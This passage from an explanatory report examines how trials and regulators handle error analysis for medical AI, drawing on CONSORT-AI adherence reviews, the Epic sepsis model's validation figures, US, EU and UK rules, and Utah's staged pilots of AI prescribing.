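This split is invented, and the real one could be quite different. But given the remark about "relatively few" trials, probably nowhere near 50 of them had analysed their errors.

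The reviewers' ties to CONSORT-AI may also have affected the 2024 review's findings. The review team included all five of the guideline's named authors, who were especially well placed to know what each item meant but also had some interest in finding that trialists could follow it.

The median concordance of 90% is even less informative about errors. A trial that omitted only its error analysis would have a concordance of 98%, since it would miss one item of 51. The typical trial missed about five items, and some items were missing far more often than others. Only 20% of trials stated the version of the algorithm, and 42% stated whether others could access the system or its code. So even when a trial describes its errors, a hospital may be unable to tell whether they came from the version it is being offered.

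### Later trials, including chatbots

Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025), in *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, scored 19 trials yes or no on each AI item. Only two trials satisfied item 19.

The most recent evidence concerns generative AI, almost all of it language models. In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) examined 74 reports published up to April 2026. They split each CONSORT-AI item into questions and counted the item as met only if a report satisfied every question that applied. For item 19, they checked whether a report described how errors were identified, which errors occurred, what these implied, and how to reduce the risk, or explained why there was no error analysis. Twenty-seven of the 74 reports satisfied the item.

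| Review | Trials or reports | Latest publication date | Satisfied item 19 | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plana and colleagues | 41 | October 2021 | 3 (7%) | No allowance described for items that do not apply |
| Martindale and colleagues | 65 | September 2022 | 50 (77%) | "Not applicable" counts as met |
| Zhong and colleagues | 19 | November 2024 | 2 (11%) | Yes or no |
| Ko and colleagues | 74 | April 2026 | 27 (36%) | All applicable questions must be met |

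The reviewers used different rules on different kinds of trial, so the table does not establish a trend. The 36% may reflect too harsh a standard, since the questions about implications and risk reduction come from the explanation that accompanies CONSORT-AI, not from the item itself. A report could have failed even if it included an error count and the method used to find the errors. The 11% comes from only 19 trials, so it is compatible with a true rate from 1% to 33%.

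Ko and colleagues treated item 19 as applicable to all 74 of their reports, including those of mental health chatbots. The 2024 review took a different approach, finding errors in AI-delivered therapy hard to define. A 2023 review of ophthalmology trials by Pattathil and colleagues found no reported performance errors, though it is hard to believe that none of the systems made any.

### Harm to patients

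Published studies contain even less about errors that reached patients. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (2026) covers 11 studies of systems that advise clinicians. Three reported errors or malfunctions, mostly incidental, such as poor images and software glitches. Two had planned to monitor adverse events, mainly by asking patients about side effects. The studies that covered harms found no severe ones attributable to the AI, which is weak evidence of safety because so few studies had a system for detecting harms. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overruled it, so readers would not see near misses either.

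Kale, Hogg and colleagues planned a review that could provide much better figures. According to their protocol, *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, they will record the frequency and severity of AI errors and patient harms in randomised trials. They will also compare the groups treated with and without AI, and check whether authors analysed errors by subgroup. They began collecting data in April 2024 but do not appear to have published results by early December 2026. In preliminary searches, they found that trial reports often did not mention adverse events.

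Nobody can say how often medical AI harms patients. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) notes that the literature contains no single estimate of the number of patients harmed out of all those exposed. A review of trials would provide only part of the answer, because just 2.5% of the 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States were linked to registered prospective trials, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026).

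### Performance in different groups

Plana and colleagues found that 11 of the 41 trial reports gave participants' race and ethnicity, while 40 gave their sex. All 11 were American trials, and 26 of the 41 trials had no American site, so the low figure for race and ethnicity partly reflects differences in reporting between countries.

In those 11 trials, a median of 21% of participants came from groups that the National Institutes of Health regards as underrepresented in research. To show whether the system made more errors in those groups, a trial would also have to compare their results with those of other participants.

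Reviews that used TRIPOD+AI to assess prediction models show a similar contrast. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (2025), a review of AI for cancer patients, all 28 studies described their participants, but only five addressed differences in the model's performance. Average adherence to the guideline was 60%. Adherence was slightly higher among the 30 studies of oesophageal cancer in *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* (2026), with a median of 65%. Only five of these studies considered fairness, and about a third of the multicentre studies measured how much the data differed between centres.

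Reporting on fairness was no better in two smaller reviews. None of the 17 studies in *Risk prediction models for postoperative infections in patients with hip fractures* (2026) mentioned a method for addressing it. Of the nine studies in *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* (2026), one fully reported its approach to fairness and six reported nothing about it. These figures are only indirect evidence of whether studies report subgroup results, because TRIPOD+AI has separate items for fairness methods and for performance in key subgroups. A study could report the AUC separately for men and women without using any method to make the model fairer.

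The review that scored the subgroup item (23a) directly, *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (2026), found 0% adherence, but this result is difficult to interpret. The review describes the item as covering the stability of the model's performance, for example under bootstrap resampling. A study that reported separate results for older and younger patients could still have failed the item under that description. Many of the models probably also predate TRIPOD+AI, which was published in 2024.

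A more favourable review, *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer* (2025), describes high compliance with TRIPOD+AI, including consistent reporting of how the development and evaluation data differed. Most of the items it praises are basic ones that authors rarely have a reason to leave out, such as the objective, the data source and the definition of the outcome.

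### Whether journal rules help

Martindale and colleagues looked up the submission rules of the 52 journals that had published the 65 trials in their review. In May 2023, two journals required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it, although the guideline's developers had contacted the editors of more than 110 journals. Twenty-eight journals required the general CONSORT list and seven recommended it.

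Trials in journals with stricter rules had higher median concordance:

| Journal's rule | Trials | AI items | General items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI required | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| General CONSORT list required | 30 | 86% | 92% |
| Neither required | 35 | 79% | 81% |

The numbers of trials add up to 67 because two trials appear in two rows.

The first row provides almost no evidence for a mandate. It contains only two trials, both in *Lancet* journals, which have experienced editors and can choose among many submissions, so the trials might have been reported just as completely without the rule. The reviewers also checked the journals' rules in 2023, after the trials had come out, and a journal may have changed its policy in between.

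The second and third rows contain enough trials to compare, but the comparison suggests that the differences are not simply an effect of the rules. The general list doesn't cover algorithm versions or AI errors, but trials in journals that required it still had a median about one item higher on the 14 AI items. Better editors or more careful authors could explain that difference and some of the larger gap on the general items. Completing one checklist may also make authors more careful about everything else. The data can't separate these explanations.

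Comparing trials that used CONSORT-AI with those that did not raises the same problem. In the 2024 review, the ten trials that reported using it had a median concordance of 96%, compared with 84% for the 41 that mentioned no guideline, but people who choose to follow a checklist are probably more careful to begin with.

Nine of the reports examined by Ko and colleagues cited CONSORT-AI. These nine fully reported 64% of the applicable items, compared with 47% in the other reports, and were clearly better at stating whether others could access the system. They did not differ significantly from the others on item 19, which covers error analysis. Nine reports are too few to rule out a useful effect, but the result doesn't suggest that citing the guideline is enough to get error analyses reported.

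A journal could test this properly by requiring a completed checklist from a random half of the authors who submit AI trials. Martindale and colleagues propose a simpler measure, in which authors state their study type on the submission website and receive the right checklist. This would help people who had never heard of CONSORT-AI, but only after the trial was over, when they might no longer be able to tell which of the system's outputs were wrong.

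### Why authors leave out the errors

Researchers and companies have reasons not to report failures. An error analysis takes specialists' time, and a list of missed diagnoses could put off buyers or give competitors something to quote. If the main result is good, a team may see no benefit in adding an error analysis.

Ong, Johnson and Leeson (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, found that 22 of 31 published trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. The systems may have worked, or less successful trials may have gone unpublished. Ong and colleagues did not test for publication bias because they had too few studies.

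Zhong and colleagues found no significant association between whether a trial's results were positive or negative and how it reported the AI items. They could not have found one for error analysis, because only two of the 19 trials satisfied that item. Even if both had been among the eight negative trials, the p-value would have been 0.16, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Their figures for trial protocols are more useful because investigators have no results to hide when they write a protocol. Only five of 21 protocols satisfied the SPIRIT-AI item on plans for error analysis. This suggests that published trials more often lack an error analysis because nobody planned one than because somebody suppressed it. Commercial interests could still play a part, since a company that expects bad results may prefer not to plan an error analysis. The sample is small and comes only from primary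 care.

Errors are sometimes hard to count. Thirteen of the 65 trials in the 2024 review tested software that points out suspicious tissue during endoscopy. If neither the software nor the doctor notices a polyp during a colonoscopy, nobody knows it was missed. Investigators can find some of these polyps by examining each patient twice, but that makes the trial more burdensome.

Difficulty is a less convincing explanation when researchers test chatbots on written cases, because they can settle the right answers in advance. Seventeen of the reports that Ko and colleagues reviewed used such cases or other standardised scenarios, but they did not report errors significantly better than the rest.

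Authors who cannot analyse errors can satisfy CONSORT-AI with a sentence explaining why, so neither cost nor difficulty justifies saying nothing. Many authors may not know that they are expected to explain. Only ten of the 65 trials that Martindale and colleagues reviewed reported using CONSORT-AI, though all 65 were submitted after it came out.

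## Whether failure analysis should be required before clinical use

Reporting guidelines such as CONSORT-AI and TRIPOD+AI apply to authors and, where editors enforce them, to journals. They don't apply to a company that sells a system to hospitals without publishing a study, or to a hospital that uses that system. A requirement to analyse failures before clinical use would have to come from regulators, or from hospitals as a condition of buying.

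### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs and is often fatal. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American company whose software stores hospitals' patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Three years later, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients*, which tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the results were:

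| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had the condition. Most of the patients it correctly flagged had already received timely antibiotics. An alert might have made a difference for the other 183, who were 7% of all patients with sepsis.

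Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital that relied on a single outside test could have badly overestimated or underestimated the model's performance.

One possible reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score could rise after the doctor had noticed the problem. The chest drains caused a similar problem for the X-ray network.

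Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022 that is trained on each hospital's own past patients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

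| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version beat the original in all four systems; the original's AUC had ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the right threshold still varied greatly between systems. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and it could not have known this without testing the model there.

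The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one (last column of the table). If these patients count as missed, sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to 42% (0.60 × 0.70). This is a harsh way to count, since many of them were probably so ill on arrival that doctors didn't need an alert. Still, a hospital should know that the model gives no usable warning for up to three in ten of its sepsis cases.

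Wong and colleagues also compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major unexplained differences. They suspect that the model is worse at detecting sepsis that develops on a ward than sepsis present on arrival, but they did not separate the two groups. A rule requiring only the usual demographic comparisons could therefore have missed what may be the model's most important weakness.

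A mandatory test at Michigan would probably have exposed the problems with the first version of Epic's model before it was used on patients there. But an ordinary accuracy test on old records would have been enough, with no review of individual failures. The Epic case is therefore better evidence for local testing than for failure-case analysis. Reviewing the failures would then have helped determine whether the alerts came too late because the model was reacting to what doctors had already done.

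The original model stayed in use after the results were published. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Some of them may have tested it and found it worked well enough on their patients.

### Binding rules and official advice

Regulators already require some failure analysis, but the rules depend on the country and the type of software. Much of what regulators publish is advice, which a company may ignore if it can satisfy them another way.

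| Rule or document | Status in late 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on software that assesses possible cancers in images | Binding | Performance in important subsets, and situations in which the software may fail |
| US draft guidance on AI-enabled devices | Advice, not final | Performance by patient traits, site and equipment |
| US rule on decision support in certified health-record software | Binding, but officials have proposed removing the AI part | Disclosure to users |
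| EU AI Act | In force, but its duties for AI medical devices start in August 2028 | Performance for specific groups |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Binding | General safety and performance |

The strictest American rule, *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers only software that helps doctors judge whether a lump or spot on a scan is cancer. The manufacturer's test data must include enough cases from "important cohorts", such as patients with other diseases and images from different kinds of equipment, to estimate performance in each one with a confidence interval. The labelling must describe situations in which the device may fail, such as poor image quality. The Code applies the same cohort requirement to machine-learning software that takes measurements from images.

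American law already requires subgroup analysis before these products can be sold. It does not explicitly require anyone to review each wrong answer, so a weakness in cases that nobody had thought to define as a subgroup could still go unnoticed.

In October 2025 a manufacturer of radiology AI petitioned the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to exempt several types of radiology software from premarket notification, the procedure in which a company shows the agency that a new device is equivalent to one already on sale. According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), the petition covered the cancer software, and the manufacturer proposed added special controls in exchange. The FDA rejected a petition of this kind, apparently the same one, in April 2026, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *This Week at FDA*.

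In its January 2025 draft guidance for AI devices in general, the FDA recommends that labelling explain performance across important subgroups, generally including sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, location and equipment. If users can choose between thresholds, the manufacturer should give subgroup results for each one. The FDA also warns about spurious correlations, such as one between melanomas and a ruler in the photograph, which a test may miss if its images contain the same clue.

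Every page of the draft carries the words "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that the agency had made finalising the draft a top priority for the next 12 months. The agency does not appear to have finalised it by early December 2026.

Health-record software comes under a different part of the US government, the health department's technology office, now called ASTP/ONC. One of its rules covers developers whose record systems the office certifies. Healthcare Dive reported when the rule was finalised that users of predictive tools should be able to see how to use a tool, its known risks and how the developer maintains it. The required information, often called a "model card", also includes measures of validity and fairness. The rule is mainly about disclosure, and developers can mark some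 results, such as those from outside hospitals, as unavailable. It applies to tools that come as part of a certified record system, as Epic's sepsis model does.

The same office now wants to drop the model card. ASTP/ONC published the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), in December 2025 and took comments until February 2026. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the office's reasons include that the cards had not been shown to be clinically useful and that removing them fits the White House's policy of deregulating AI. ASTP/ONC still described the change as a proposal in August 2026.

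The AI Act contains the European Union's broadest duty to report performance by group. Providers of high-risk systems must document accuracy for the specific groups on whom the system is meant to be used. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give its performance for those groups. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a political agreement in May 2026 kept medical devices under these rules.

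The start date has moved. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the AI Act lists by their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The imagined collapsed-lung detector would fall under the later date. If its manufacturer put it on the market before then and didn't significantly change its design, the duties might never apply. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. Until the duties begin, EU medical device law still requires manufacturers to show that a device is safe and works for its intended purpose.

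Britain relies on its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which set general requirements for safety and performance and predate current AI. Stronger rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in June 2025, but they require manufacturers to investigate serious incidents only after they occur. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that in October 2026 British and American regulators were still working on frameworks better suited to generative AI.

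### What buyers can find out

A regulator may see a detailed subgroup analysis that a hospital never sees. Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public summaries of 903 AI devices, 505 of which mentioned a clinical performance study. Of those studies, 145 (29%) gave data by sex and 117 (23%) addressed age groups, or 16% and 13% of all 903 devices.

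These figures do not show how many companies did the analysis, because a company could have submitted it to the FDA and left it out of the summary. Such a company could publish the table with almost no extra work. Rivals might quote an unflattering number, but every company would face that risk if all of them had to publish.

### Who favours what

The clearest support for failure analysis before clinical use comes from the audit paper by Liu and colleagues and from FUTURE-AI, a guideline by Lekadir and colleagues (2025) that 117 experts from 50 countries helped to write. FUTURE-AI's 30 recommendations for building and deploying medical AI include evaluating potential biases, testing on outside data and showing that a tool works where a hospital plans to use it. Neither paper has legal force.

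Youssef and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that success at one outside hospital is weak evidence of success at the next, and that performance can change as patients, equipment and habits change. Their priority is therefore that each hospital should test a system before using it and keep testing it afterwards. The differences between the four health systems that used Epic's second version support this argument. But local tests are poor at finding rare failures, so local testing and failure analysis would work better together than alone.

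Others care most about whether patients benefit. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. London is arguing against requiring AI to be explainable, but the same reasoning applies to failure analysis. If good trials show a benefit, perhaps nobody needs to know why particular cases went wrong. But most systems have not been tested in trials, and an average benefit can hide harm to one group. Even the large study of Epic's second version was not designed to test whether the system reduced deaths.

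The American College of Radiology favours accrediting imaging departments for their use of AI, as it already does for their scanners, with checks on the AI before, during and after deployment. Accreditation could make local testing routine without a new law, but it would cover only departments that seek it.

### Staged release in Utah

A fourth approach is to release a system gradually and watch it closely. Utah is trying this with software that prescribes acne treatment. Bruce (2026) reported the state's approval on 5 October in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The company, Nolla Health, offers the service to adults in Utah without a doctor's visit. Its software examines facial photographs and clinical information, then picks from a fixed set of topical treatments. It does not treat severe acne or prescribe pills.

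ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

| Stage | Who issues the prescription | Physician's role |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | AI, after approval | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Next stage, 500 patients | AI alone | Reviews prescriptions afterwards, every day |
| Final stage | AI alone | Reviews a sample every week |

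The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. Its limits are sensible, because the worst likely outcome of a wrong acne cream is much less serious than a missed case of sepsis, and a doctor sees every early prescription. The stages also produce the list of outputs and correct answers that a failure-case analysis needs, if the doctors record each disagreement and the reason for it.

Even if the physicians found no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Acne can also look different on dark skin, where redness is harder to see. If only two of those 100 patients had dark skin, the first stage would provide almost no evidence of how well the system works for such patients, and a weekly random sample might not add many more of them. The state could ask the company to record skin tone and have physicians review more cases from patients with dark skin.

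Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. That is encouraging, but a failure analysis would start with the remaining 4% or so. A disagreement over which cream to use would matter far less than a case where the system mistook another skin disease for acne.

An earlier Utah pilot was more controversial. Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says physicians review its output for the first 250 patients. In the second phase the company checks 10% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board called for the programme's immediate suspension.

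How much a state can permit is also uncertain. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began. If it did, federal requirements would apply in addition to Utah's stages.

### Would a mandate cost too much?

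Companies and hospitals would have to pay for a mandatory analysis. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could discourage investment and delay useful products. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) objects to the EU's decision to keep medical devices under the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The trade group had wanted manufacturers to meet those requirements through existing device law alone.

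Duplicate paperwork is a fair complaint, but regulators can accept one analysis for several purposes. The new EU regulation lets the European Commission limit AI Act duties where device law already gives the same protection. Cost is a weaker reason to drop the analysis itself. If a doctor spent 15 minutes on each of 200 wrong outputs, the review would take 50 hours. Checking how often the system succeeded on similar patients would take longer, as it did in the hip-fracture audit, but most companies that can run a large accuracy study could afford it.

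Poor systems also cost money. The first Epic model wrongly flagged 6,128 stays in the Michigan data. If a nurse spent ten minutes on each, the false alerts would take about 1,020 hours.

Requiring failure analysis would be a heavier burden for a hospital that builds a small tool for its own use. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed regulating models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves under separate rules from those for commercial devices, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Separate rules seem reasonable for a tool that sorts appointment requests, but less so if they would let a hospital avoid a failure review by writing its own sepsis model.

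Riskier devices should get a deeper failure analysis. In a discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to assess risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the paper's approach of considering both how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The acne software acts alone but can do only limited harm. A sepsis alert only gives advice, but missing a case can be fatal. Both should have their errors reviewed, but the sepsis review should cover more cases and involve more specialists.

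### Would patients lose by waiting?

If a system saves lives, delaying its use for testing means that some patients die who could have been saved. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites studies in which each hour of delay in treating sepsis was associated with a 4% increase in mortality. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, Boussina and colleagues (2024) found that mortality among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after a San Diego health system introduced a different model. If the model caused that fall, a delay that affected 500 patients with sepsis would lead to nine or ten more deaths. The study compared periods before and after the model was introduced, so other improvements in care could explain some of the benefit.

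This is the best argument against a slow mandate, but it assumes the system works. Delaying the first Epic model at Michigan would have harmed patients much less, since it rarely flagged people whom doctors had been slow to treat. A hospital doesn't know whether a system works before testing it.

Much of the testing can also happen without delaying clinical use. A hospital can run the system on archived records while it negotiates the contract, and then run it silently on current patients while it trains staff. If the early results are very good, the regulator could allow limited use and require the rest of the analysis by a fixed date.

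Postponing the analysis until after release can make it less reliable, because a system in use changes the data. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis depended partly on those orders, and they acknowledge that this could have made the second Epic model look more accurate than it was. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

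### Small groups and empty paperwork

Some patient groups are too small to provide enough data for a reliable test. A rule that required proof of performance in every group, however rare, would keep useful software off the market indefinitely, or tempt companies to define their groups so broadly that each one was large enough.

A workable rule would accept raw counts and an "untested" label for groups too small to study, and the regulator could set a date for a new analysis. The American rule on cancer software is stricter and requires "sufficient numbers" from important cohorts. That requirement is sensible for common equipment or stages of disease, but applying it to every rare condition would be unreasonable.

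A more difficult objection is that the requirement could become box-ticking. Companies could produce long documents that nobody reads, and the American proposal to abolish model cards relies partly on the claim that they have not proved useful. Regulators could also encourage the wrong analyses by demanding the same list of subgroups from everyone. Such a list could have missed the suspected weakness of Epic's second version on the wards.

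Failure analysis would be more useful if it had to go to someone with the authority to act on it. An FDA reviewer can refuse to clear a device, and a hospital committee can refuse to buy one, but a doctor who opens a model card mid-shift can do little about a bad result. Regulators could also ask for the model's wrong outputs and pick some for an independent specialist to review, a request that a company could not easily satisfy with a standard paragraph. These measures would not guarantee a careful analysis, but the failure of a disclosure rule is weak evidence against a rule that lets someone block a device's clearance or purchase.

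### Would a mandate create two-tier care?

Requiring failure analysis before clinical use could deprive some patients of AI in two ways. A company that finds poor results in one group may exclude that group instead of improving the system. And if every hospital must test every system, those with few specialists may have to go without AI.

Exclusion can protect patients in the short term, but it is unfair if it is permanent. A regulator could approve the system for the groups in which it works, on condition that the company collects more data on the excluded groups and the hospital checks that those groups' waiting times don't increase.

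Even without a mandate, hospitals already differ in how much they test their predictive models. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test. Patients at poorer hospitals may therefore already be getting AI that nobody has tested on people like them.

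If every hospital had to analyse failures without help, poorer hospitals would probably give up some useful systems. Sharing the work would avoid much of this. The four health systems in the second Epic study used the same definitions and measures, ran the analysis separately and pooled only the results, so no patient data left any site. A regional centre or the company could prepare a similar test for small hospitals, which would then need someone to run it and a doctor to review the missed cases.
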